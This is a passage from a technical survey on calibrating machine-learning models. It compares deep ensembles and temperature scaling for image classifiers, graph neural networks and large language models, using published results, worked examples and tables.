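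Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement from one wide MNIST network. He selected ten overlapping parts of the network, each able to classify digits by itself, and treated them as an ensemble. Their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks. But he chose the parts to be as different as possible, so the result shows that a network can contain varied parts, not that averaging over them causes the loss. The entropy of the parts' average prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's entropy. Results on large image classifiers were mixed, and Kirsch presents the hidden ensemble as a hypothesis.

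### Graph neural networks

Most of the evidence for deep ensembles comes from images. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and links, such as roads or molecules. Each layer of a graph neural network updates every node with information from its neighbours, which is called message passing.

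The study began with a failure on a task called PEMS, in which models learn traffic speeds at some points of a road network and predict the speeds at others. Vieira and colleagues had each ensemble member learn a variance, as in the original recipe for regression. They compared the ensemble with a constant baseline that predicts the mean and variance of the training data everywhere.

| Method | NLL | RMSE |
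|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant guess but had a far worse NLL, because its predicted variances were much too small. These variances were sometimes highest at points where the model had been given the speed, whereas the Gaussian process's variances grew with distance from those points, as they should. A Gaussian process suits this task particularly well because speeds vary smoothly along roads and the data have few other features to learn from.

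A rough calculation suggests that much of the failure was correctable. If the ensemble had used a single variance that matched its actual errors, its NLL would have been about $\log(16.4/13.6) \approx 0.19$ lower than the constant guess's. The result, about 1.18, would also have beaten the Bayesian network. Estimating that variance would require held-out data, as temperature scaling does. Averaging five overconfident networks could not make the same correction because the networks hardly disagreed.

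Vieira and colleagues then used seven more datasets. The table gives the NLL on the six that they analyse in most detail.

| Dataset | Task | Constant guess | One network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | classify nodes | 1.792 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| Tolokers2 | classify nodes | 0.525 | 0.371 | 0.367 |
| MolHIV | classify molecules | 0.141 | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| Artnetviews | predict a number per node | 1.425 | 0.993 | 0.958 |
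| Chameleon | predict a number per node | 1.415 | 0.868 | 0.749 |
| QM9 (5% sample) | predict a number per molecule | 1.404 | 0.833 | 0.803 |

Here the ensembles easily beat the constant guess but barely improved on one network. To express the gain, the researchers calculated how much more probability the ensemble gave to the true labels:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = e^{\,\text{NLL}_{\text{one}} - \text{NLL}_{\text{ensemble}}}$$

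The gain was below 1% on all three classification datasets, compared with about 20% in well-known studies of image classification. The first ImageNet experiment with deep ensembles found a similar gain of 16% from five networks. In regression, graph ensembles typically gained about 5%. The largest gain was about 14%, on Chameleon, with a wide margin of error. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results.

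The small gains in regression came mostly from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's mean with the variance of one randomly chosen member. On Artnetviews and QM9, this combination had nearly the same NLL as the full ensemble, so the variance due to disagreement among members contributed almost nothing. Calibration worsened on two datasets, including Chameleon, where the calibration error rose from 0.137 to 0.266.

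Vieira and colleagues call the underlying problem "epistemic collapse". The members' predictions are so similar that the epistemic part of the ensemble's uncertainty almost disappears. In classification, this part rarely exceeded a tenth of the maximum possible entropy. In regression, it was well below the aleatoric part, whereas an earlier study of images found it to be about five times as large.

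The members also did not disagree more when they made more mistakes. They were trained on nodes whose neighbours had few links to one another and tested on nodes in tightly linked neighbourhoods. On Artnetviews, the share of variation that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, but its gain in likelihood over one network stayed below 3%.

The members had different weights, and averaging those weights into a single network generally gave worse results than one member. This does not show that the members had found meaningfully different solutions, because networks with the same hidden units in a different order would also average badly. Such networks make the same predictions, so different weights do not guarantee different predictions.

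### Why graph networks agree

Message passing tends to give neighbouring nodes similar predictions, and Vieira and colleagues proved that this limits disagreement. They measured smoothness with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences between the predictions of linked nodes.

Take three nodes in a row. The outer nodes have known values of 0 and 1, which every network fits exactly, and the networks must predict the value $z$ of the middle node. The energy is

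$$z^2 + (1-z)^2 = 0.5 + 2(z - 0.5)^2$$

The smoothest prediction, 0.5, has an energy of 0.5. If training produces networks with an average energy of at most 0.6, the average of $(z-0.5)^2$ is at most 0.05, and so is the variance of the predictions. If the average energy could be as high as 2.5, the variance could reach 1.

The general bound has the same form. When every network fits the training nodes exactly, the variance summed over all nodes is at most

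$$\frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here $\rho$ is the limit on average energy, $E_{\min}$ is the lowest energy that fits the training nodes, and $\lambda$ is smaller when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. In the example, $\lambda = 2$.

The bound applies to predictions about nodes, so it does not explain the agreement on molecules. It also leaves out how training works. The Bayesian network on PEMS used message passing too, but its uncertainty estimates were much better, so smoothness does not rule out useful uncertainty. Among the three main regression datasets, disagreement was highest on Chameleon, where neighbours often have different values. This result fits the theory but does not confirm it.

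### When is disagreement evidence of ignorance?

If two members predict different classes for the same input, at least one is wrong, and the training data were not enough to settle the answer for that kind of network. Disagreement is therefore evidence that a single member might be mistaken. It is weaker evidence that the ensemble is mistaken, because averaging the members' predictions removes the part of their Brier score that comes from disagreement and leaves the error they share. Disagreement can indicate this shared error only if inputs that cause disagreement also tend to cause shared error.

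We can infer even less from agreement among the networks. In the three-node example, suppose the middle node is a road with an unexpected traffic jam and its true value is 5. All the networks may still predict about 0.5, because they are all biased toward smooth predictions. Training leads to the same answer each time, so their agreement doesn't show that the data support it.

The amount of disagreement also depends on the members' width, so a threshold chosen for one ensemble may not suit another. Disagreement can still rank inputs usefully within an ensemble. A fair test is whether it identifies mistakes or unfamiliar inputs better than the members' average uncertainty, which a single network can estimate. Abe and colleagues found little sign that disagreement adds information on shifted images of familiar classes, but Kirsch's results on house numbers make it more plausible that it does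 so when the classes are new.

Active learning uses a model's epistemic uncertainty to choose which examples people should label next. But if an ensemble's members disagree about an input because each network is too small, a larger network may resolve the disagreement without new labels.

Members can also disagree for more informative reasons than their random starts. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) trained each member for a different degree of shift between training and future data. In an ensemble of five, one member learns from all the examples in each batch, and the others learn only from the hardest 87.5%, 75%, 62.5% or 50%. Their disagreement then shows how much a prediction depends on assuming that the two kinds of data are similar. They report better detection of unfamiliar inputs than with a deep ensemble, but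 part of the improvement may come from measuring uncertainty by the range of the members' probabilities for each class instead of the entropy split.

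## Should an ensemble be calibrated before or after averaging?

To combine temperature scaling with a deep ensemble, one can either fit a temperature to each member and then average the scaled probabilities, or average first and fit a single temperature to the result. On ordinary test data, averaging first usually gives better calibration, because the average of several calibrated forecasts tends to be underconfident. Under dataset shift, that underconfidence can be an advantage.

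### Why the average is underconfident

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two calibrated forecasters each give either an 80% or a 20% chance of rain. They use separate evidence, so their mistakes are independent. The odds of rain start at 1 to 1, and each forecast of 80% multiplies them by 4. When both forecasters say 80%, the odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is 80%. A temperature of 0.5, fitted after averaging, would double the log-odds and turn 80% into 94%.

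If the second forecaster copied the first, the second forecast would add no evidence, and 80% would be correct. If the second forecaster copied the first on half of all days and worked independently on the rest, it would rain on 86% of the days when both said 80%. The members of a deep ensemble also fall between copying and full independence, because they learn from the same data and make many of the same mistakes.

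Averaging can still improve calibration when the members are overconfident. Suppose the same two forecasters, with the copying, say 95% and 5% where they should say 80% and 20%. They agree on 84% of days, and on those days the outcome they favor happens 86% of the time, which is closer to 95% than the 80% each forecaster gets alone. On the other days the average is 50%, which is correct.

| Forecasters | ECE of each one | ECE of the average |
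|---|---|---|
| Calibrated (80% and 20%) | 0 | 0.048 |
| Overconfident (95% and 5%) | 0.15 | 0.078 |

Averaging lowers confidence in both cases, which helps only the forecasters who had too much of it.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, give a general argument. An ensemble's confidence in its predicted class is never higher than the average confidence of its members in their own predicted classes:

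$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{mk} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k\, p_{mk}$$

The two sides are equal only when some class is the top choice of every member. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence over a test set equals their average accuracy, so the ensemble's average confidence is at most that accuracy. The ensemble is therefore underconfident whenever it is more accurate than its members are on average, as it usually is. Wu and Gales also apply the argument to each level of confidence separately, which requires assuming that the members and the ensemble reach that level on the same inputs.

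### Experiments with few training images

*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2021) studies the problem mainly on small training sets, such as 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 or 5,000 from CIFAR-100. With so little data, many people use mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Networks trained on such targets are typically underconfident on ordinary photographs, and averaging their predictions makes this worse.

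The researchers trained 30 networks with mixup on each of five image datasets and compared four procedures:

- averaging without any calibration
- fitting a temperature to each network, then averaging
- applying one shared temperature to every network, chosen to give the average the best NLL
- averaging, then fitting one temperature to the result, which they call "pool-then-calibrate"

Plain averaging gave much better NLL and Brier scores than a single temperature-scaled network but a much worse ECE. Giving each network its own temperature before averaging did not fully solve this, because averaging nearly calibrated networks made the ensemble underconfident. The last two procedures performed about equally well and kept the gains in NLL and Brier score without worsening calibration. On small datasets, pool-then-calibrate could halve the ECE of a standard deep ensemble. The best temperature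 was below 1 in every experiment, so scaling always raised the ensemble's confidence. Replacing the average with a median, or dropping outlying predictions, did not consistently help.

Other kinds of model averaging have the same problem. With mixup on the full CIFAR-100 training set, averaging 20 models raised the ECE of Monte Carlo dropout from 4.9% to 9.1% and that of SWAG from 3.3% to 5.5%.

The effect does not depend on mixup or on scarce data. The next table gives results for networks trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images without mixup.

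| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| One network with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of networks with their own temperatures | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

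Calibrating the members first more than doubled the ensemble's ECE, from 5.9% to 13.2%. The scaled networks were 70.8% accurate with an ECE of 2.1%, so their average confidence was at most 72.9%, and by the inequality above, the ensemble's could be no higher. Since the ensemble was 78.4% accurate, it was underconfident by at least 5.5 percentage points. The rest of the error probably comes from images on which the networks chose different classes.

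The final temperature lowered the ECE of the plain ensemble by almost half, but its benefit looks smaller on NLL, a proper score, which fell only from 0.782 to 0.770. Most of the improvement over a single network came from averaging. A single scaled network even had the lowest ECE in the table, despite being much less accurate than any of the ensembles.

### The opposite result under dataset shift

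Roschewitz and colleagues tested both orders on ensembles of three networks, using eight tasks with realistic shifts. On ordinary test data, fitting the temperature after averaging gave a lower ECE on five of the tasks (mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and both tasks with unfamiliar subtypes). On shifted data, fitting temperatures to the members before averaging was consistently better. The same pattern held for energy-based scaling, and for networks trained with label smoothing and entropy regularization.

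A likely explanation is that two errors partly cancel. Calibrating the members first leaves the ensemble underconfident on ordinary data, and a shift usually pushes it towards overconfidence. In a made-up two-class case, an average of calibrated members has a confidence of 0.80 on ordinary data and 0.74 on shifted data. A further temperature of 0.80 would correct the underconfidence on ordinary data.

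| Data | Accuracy | Confidence with calibrated members | Confidence after a further temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Shifted | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The further temperature removes the gap of 0.05 on ordinary data but widens the gap on shifted data from 0.04 to 0.09. If this also happens in real ensembles, calibrating first makes them less confident on all data rather than better at recognising a shift. Adding pictures of textures to the held-out data had much the same effect on single networks, so doing both may lower confidence too much. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues found that the textures often worsened calibration on shifted data, and even more on ordinary data, whether they calibrated before or after averaging.

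The makeup of the ensembles may also matter. Roschewitz and colleagues drew three networks at random from a pool that included different architectures, so one ensemble could contain a small convolutional network and a large vision transformer. Such networks can differ in how overconfident they are, and an overconfident member has too much influence on the average. Suppose three networks are choosing between "dog" and "cat". Two give "dog" a probability of 0.7 and the third gives "cat" 0.99, so the average for "cat" is 0.53. If the third network's own temperature lowers its 0.99 to 0.80, the average falls to 0.47 and the ensemble predicts "dog". A temperature fitted after averaging cannot change the predicted class. In a standard deep ensemble, all the members have the same design and are likely to be overconfident to a similar degree, so fitting separate temperatures makes less difference.

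Rahaman and Thiery also ran one test on shifted data, in which networks trained with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images classified images with added noise. A single network had an ECE of 6.6%, plain averaging raised it to 15.1%, and a temperature fitted after averaging lowered it to 1.7%. This does not contradict the later study, because Rahaman and Thiery did not try calibrating the members first on the noisy images. But it shows that the benefit of lower confidence depends on the ensemble. This one was probably already so underconfident that the noise did not make it overconfident.

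The choice of order therefore depends on the expected data. Averaging before calibrating is the better choice when new data are expected to resemble the held-out data. The evidence for calibrating the members first comes from small ensembles whose members differ in design, and none of these studies compared the two orders under realistic shifts for ensembles whose members share a design.

### Tuning the members for the ensemble

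If averaging lowers confidence, an ensemble may work best when its members are slightly overconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested this by choosing settings according to the NLL of the whole ensemble instead of single networks. They used photographs (CIFAR-10), graphs (NCI1), tabular data on forest cover (Covertype) and news articles (AG News).

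For temperature scaling, they compared a separate temperature for each member with one shared temperature. They applied the shared temperature to every member's logits and fitted it by minimizing the NLL of the averaged prediction. The table gives the ensemble's ECE with 5% of the training data held out to fit the temperatures.

| Dataset | Members | No temperature | One temperature per member | One shared temperature |
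|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| NCI1 | 4 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Covertype | 8 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| AG News | 8 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Separate temperatures made calibration worse on three of the four datasets. The shared temperature was never worse than separate ones. Compared with no temperature scaling, it clearly helped only on CIFAR-10, raised the error on NCI1, and changed the NLL by at most 0.003 on any dataset. These ensembles were already fairly well calibrated, so there was little to gain. In a smaller comparison, a temperature fitted after averaging gave almost the same NLL and ECE as a shared one applied before averaging, which agrees with Rahaman and Thiery.

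The amount of held-out data mattered more. With only 50 held-out images from CIFAR-10, the shared temperature raised the average NLL from 0.129 to 0.544, probably because the ensemble sometimes classified all 50 correctly, which makes the best temperature close to zero. With an error rate of about 4%, this would happen about one time in eight. Rahaman and Thiery also fitted temperatures on 50 images, but their networks made many more mistakes because they had so little training data. Holding out too much data also hurts, because it leaves less for training. Fredsgaard and Schmidt usually had the best results when they held out 1% to 5%.

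Joint tuning helped most with early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving. Each member normally stops at its own best point. When all the members continued until the ensemble stopped improving, they trained for longer, and the ensemble had lower error and NLL on all four datasets. The individual members generally had worse NLL and calibration than when they were stopped separately. Temperature scaling then gave no significant further benefit, presumably because averaging had already offset the members' extra overconfidence.

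Tuning weight decay for the ensemble gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble did best with about 25% less weight decay than a single network, and its ECE fell from 0.009 to 0.006. On Covertype, the best value for the ensemble was about two thirds lower than for a single network, and using it reduced classification errors but raised the ECE from 0.001 to 0.004. This tuning also requires training a whole ensemble for every candidate value, whereas joint early stopping adds little overhead if the members train in parallel.

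### Scaling disagreement separately

A single temperature fitted after averaging uses only the average, so it cannot distinguish members that are all unsure from members that confidently disagree. JUCAL (joint uncertainty calibration), the method of Heiss and colleagues, adds a second number to make this distinction. If $f_m$ is the vector of logits from member $m$ and $\bar f$ is the average of these vectors, the prediction is

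$$p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}\right)$$

The number $c_1$ is a shared temperature, which mainly adjusts the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The number $c_2$ adjusts the epistemic part by stretching or shrinking the differences between members. The method is the same as using one shared temperature when $c_2 = 1$, and it removes the disagreement between members when $c_2 = 0$. JUCAL chooses both numbers by minimising the NLL on held-out data.

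The table gives an example with two inputs to a two-class ensemble of two networks. For each input, it shows the ensemble's confidence with $c_1 = 1$ and the gap between each network's two logits.

| Input | Logit gaps | Confidence at $c_2 = 1$ | Confidence at $c_2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks agree | 1 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Networks disagree | 4 and 0 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Doubling $c_2$ changes the second pair of gaps to 6 and −2 and leaves the first pair unchanged. The ensemble becomes much less confident about the second input only, which reverses the ranking of the two inputs by confidence. With two classes, a temperature fitted after averaging cannot reverse that ranking.

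Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks. They built ensembles of 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models, such as versions of BERT and GPT-2, adding models one at a time according to how much each improved the ensemble's NLL on held-out data. The table compares JUCAL's test NLL with that of a single temperature fitted after averaging.

| Task | 5 models, one temperature | 5 models, JUCAL | 50 models, one temperature | 50 models, JUCAL |
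|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| News | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| SST-2 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| SetFit | 0.543 | 0.497 | 0.531 | 0.497 |
| Tweet | 0.501 | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.468 |
| IMDB | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.098 |

JUCAL lowered the NLL on every task, by 1% to 17% for ensembles of 5 and by 2% to 13% for ensembles of 50. On four of the six tasks, 5 models with JUCAL did better than 50 models with one temperature, and took about a tenth of the compute to run. JUCAL also shortened the lists of classes needed to include the correct answer 99% of the time. On SetFit, the average list from 50 models shrank from 2.65 classes to 2.23.

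The advantage was smaller when the language models had been fine-tuned on only 10% of the data. In that setting, with ensembles of 50, JUCAL tied with the single temperature on Tweet and was very slightly worse on IMDB. DBpedia was the only dataset where 5 models with JUCAL beat 50 models with a single temperature.

Part of the gain may come from scaling the members before averaging rather than from $c_2$. Heiss and colleagues found that temperature scaling before averaging also improved the ranking of uncertain cases and shortened the lists. Their text ensembles also mixed several kinds of language model, so there was more disagreement for $c_2$ to adjust than there might be with five copies of one design. They fitted the two numbers on fairly large held-out sets, and the test data came from the same source, so it is unknown whether a fitted $c_2$ still works after a shift.

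There is some evidence that JUCAL's epistemic term measures a lack of data. In ensembles of 50 models, this term was substantially lower on all six tasks after training on the full data than after training on a tenth of it. The aleatoric term showed no consistent decrease.

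## Do the two methods work for large language models?

Temperature scaling often improves a language model's calibration, but a temperature fitted on one kind of question can make calibration worse on another. Deep ensembles are harder to adapt because training several large models from scratch costs too much for almost everyone. People usually fine-tune several copies of one existing model instead, but the resulting models share many of their mistakes.

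### From classes to answers

A large language model is a classifier that runs repeatedly. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. It picks one as the next token, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

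$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

For multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D can serve as class probabilities, so the task is much like ordinary classification. Free-text answers are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question of whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are the same answer, so the model's confidence in it should include the probabilities of both.

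Calibration can therefore refer to a model's probabilities for individual tokens (next-token calibration) or for the meanings of its answers (semantic calibration). Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so researchers estimate the probability of each meaning by sampling. They generate perhaps ten answers, use a smaller language model to group those that mean the same thing, and take each group's share of the answers as the model's confidence in that meaning. If eight of the ten answers mean "Shylock", the confidence in that answer is 0.8.

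This estimate needs only text, so it works for commercial models that don't provide logits. Temperature scaling is also possible if a service returns the probabilities of all tokens. Some services return only the few most likely tokens, which is not enough for an exact calculation because scaling also changes the probabilities of the missing tokens.

Temperature scaling preserves the order of tokens by probability, but when an answer can be worded in several ways, it can change which answer is most probable, and so the language model's accuracy. Suppose the correct answer, "Shylock", has a probability of 0.4, and three wordings of a wrong answer have 0.2 each. If each wording is a single token, the wrong answer leads by 0.60 to 0.40. At a temperature of 0.5, "Shylock" leads by 0.57 to 0.43, because squaring the probabilities and renormalising them increases the share of the most likely wording.

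### Two uses of temperature

Most people who set a language model's temperature do so by hand to make the text more or less varied, not to calibrate the model, and they use no labelled data and don't check the model's confidence. The two uses coincide when confidence is estimated from sampled answers, because a temperature fitted to improve calibration also affects which answers the model generates.

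Mattei and Loureiro show that raising the temperature can make a language model's output less varied when the temperature is applied to one token at a time. Software applies it this way because tempering whole texts exactly would require adjusting the probability of every possible text, which is infeasible.

Their example is a model that writes two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with a probability of 0.51. After a 1, the second token is about equally likely to be 0 or 1, but after a 0 it is nearly always 0. The table gives the entropy of the whole output, calculated from their numbers.

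| Temperature | Probability that the first token is 1 | Entropy of both tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.053 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 1.074 |

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes each choice more random, but it also makes the model more likely to pick the first token after which the second is predictable. The effect here is tiny, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters in real language models. They also cite experiments in which temperature was only very weakly correlated with the creativity of a model's text.

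### Calibration after pretraining and alignment

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, using NLL as the loss. Later training turns this base model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

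OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early and influential example of RLHF making calibration worse. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, ECE rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after RLHF.

Base models are also fairly well calibrated about the meanings of their answers, although nobody trains them for it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found this on open-ended questions and proposed that it happens because training tends to find easy ways to reduce the loss. Suppose that on some kind of question, a base model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, but the first is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the first answer's probability to 60% would reduce the average loss from 0.78 to 0.67.

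The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer. Step-by-step reasoning prevents this because the answer depends on reasoning that the model has not yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues found that both step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning damaged semantic calibration. They measured confidence by sampling, and other measures, such as asking a model to state its confidence, could behave differently.

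The objective of RLHF helps explain the damage. If people prefer one answer 60% of the time, a model that maximizes reward alone should always give that answer. In practice, a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its earlier version, and the ideal result is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Suppose two answers start at 0.6 and 0.4, the first has a reward one point higher, and $\beta = 0.5$. The first answer's probability rises to 0.92, although the evidence for it has not changed.

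If the reward in this formula were simply the logarithm of the old probability, RLHF would raise each probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescale. This is the same as lowering the temperature, so raising it again would restore the original probabilities. Real rewards depend on much else, such as tone and length, and no single temperature can reverse the changes these cause.

### One fitted temperature for the meaning of answers

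Lamb and colleagues tested whether a temperature fitted to tokens also improves semantic calibration. They used three assistant models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. On two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the models had to answer from memory. On the third, SQuAD, they were given a passage containing the answer.

For each model and dataset, the researchers fitted a temperature on about 60,000 questions and tested it on 2,000 others, with ten sampled answers per question. They compared it with fixed temperatures of 1 and 0.5, which earlier studies had used, and with two more flexible methods. Vector scaling gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and constant. Adaptive temperature scaling uses an extra network layer to set a temperature for each position in the text.

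The table shows calibration error when confidence is the share of samples with the same meaning. This calibration error is like ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of predictions.

| Dataset and model | Fixed, labelled 1 | Fixed, labelled 0.5 | Fitted (temperature) | Vector scaling | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 (1.26) | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 (1.80) | 0.170 | 0.204 |
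| TriviaQA, Mistral | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 (1.18) | 0.109 | 0.152 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 (2.00) | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 (2.41) | 0.314 | 0.315 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 (1.70) | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| SQuAD, Llama | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 (1.38) | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| SQuAD, Qwen | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 (1.75) | 0.050 | 0.056 |
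| SQuAD, Mistral | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 (1.09) | 0.090 | 0.112 |

The labels on the two fixed temperatures are probably swapped. Every fitted temperature in the table is above 1, so the models were overconfident, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 should have made them more overconfident. The table shows the opposite on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

On the two datasets without passages, the fitted temperature had the lowest error in five of six cases and nearly tied for lowest in the sixth. It never had the lowest error on SQuAD, where the models answered about 95% of questions correctly and were already well calibrated. Brier scores followed the same pattern. Compared with the better fixed temperature, the fitted temperature improved Llama's score from 0.240 to 0.200 on Natural Questions but worsened it from 0.051 to 0.067 on SQuAD.

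The fitted temperature also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which temperature scaling hardly does for classifiers. On SQuAD, Qwen's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time with the fitted temperature, compared with 62% with the better fixed temperature. This is probably because all ten samples often agree at low temperatures, so many questions tie at a confidence of 1. At a higher temperature, the samples include other answers on questions where the model gives those answers appreciable probability.

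Lamb and colleagues argue that the flexible methods did worse because they can reduce their loss by adjusting the probabilities of filler words, which carry little of an answer's meaning, while a single temperature has to suit the whole text. The argument is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it because they tried only one learning rate for each method. For Llama and Qwen, vector scaling gave almost the same errors as the column labelled 0.5. If that column really shows a temperature of 1, vector scaling barely changed the models' probabilities, and training it for longer or with a higher learning rate might have helped.

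Grouping answers by meaning adds some error. In a check of 100 questions, the groups were right 94% of the time, and most mistakes came from putting differently worded refusals in separate groups.

### Temperatures that do not transfer

An image classifier usually has one task, but people ask the same language model about law, cooking and algebra. The fitted temperatures in the table differ even between two sets of factual questions. For Qwen, the temperature was 1.80 on TriviaQA and 2.41 on Natural Questions. For Mistral, it was 1.18 on TriviaQA and 1.70 on Natural Questions.

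Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured how much calibration suffers when the temperature is fitted on the wrong kind of data. They tested four models that had been through RLHF or a related method on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects. They fitted one temperature on similar questions and another on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and replies. The last column shows their own method, CALM, trained on Alpaca. All figures are ECEs.

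| Model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

A temperature fitted on questions similar to the test questions worked well on every model. A temperature fitted on Alpaca raised the calibration error on two models, lowered it slightly on Mistral and worked almost as well as the first on OLMo 2. Alpaca differs from the test questions in format as well as subject, since its answers are written replies and the test answers are single letters. Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment with free-text answers in both training and testing, but it did not include temperature scaling.

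CALM fine-tunes the model, training its existing weights further, and also learns a multiplier and a constant for each token in the vocabulary. It chooses these to make predictions on held-out inputs more spread out, while the weights still have to fit the training data. CALM did better than the Alpaca temperature on three of the four models, but a temperature fitted on similar questions did better than CALM on all four. CALM also lowered Mistral's accuracy by about eight percentage points, whereas temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged. For a user with similar labelled questions, temperature scaling is simpler and works better here.

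### Errors that cancel out

Even with questions from the right source, a model can be overconfident on some and underconfident on others. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on every question but is right on 80% of the history questions and 60% of the chemistry questions. If the two subjects are equally common, its overall accuracy is 70% and the ECE is zero. No function of the confidence alone can calibrate the model on both subjects, since it would have to turn 0.7 into 0.8 for history and 0.6 for chemistry.

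Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such groups without naming subjects in advance. They define the local error as

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $f$ is the confidence. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.1 for history and −0.1 for chemistry. A single outcome says almost nothing about $\delta$, so the method averages over similar inputs. It trains a small network to place inputs near one another when their errors have the same sign, with a penalty that stops it from isolating individual examples and fitting noise.

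The researchers applied this to 12 base models on four datasets. Three contain exam questions, and in the fourth, the model predicts which of two replies a person preferred. They used the learned map to divide new test data into overconfident and underconfident groups. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the worse group's calibration error exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. On average, these groups contained 41% of the test examples.

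Temperature scaling lowered the overall calibration error, but its effect was less consistent within individual groups, and it often worsened calibration on inputs where the model had been well calibrated. A correction based on the local averages lowered the error in both miscalibrated groups without raising it in the rest. In several model families, calibration varied more between inputs as model size increased, perhaps because larger models improve faster on some subjects than on others. If this trend holds for the largest models, a single temperature will suit them less well, although the study included no RLHF-trained models.

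### Asking a model to be random

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose et al., 2026) uses "calibration" in another sense. It tests whether a model asked for random numbers from a stated distribution gives answers that follow that distribution. This is unrelated to confidence that an answer is correct, but it clearly shows a limit of adjusting the temperature.

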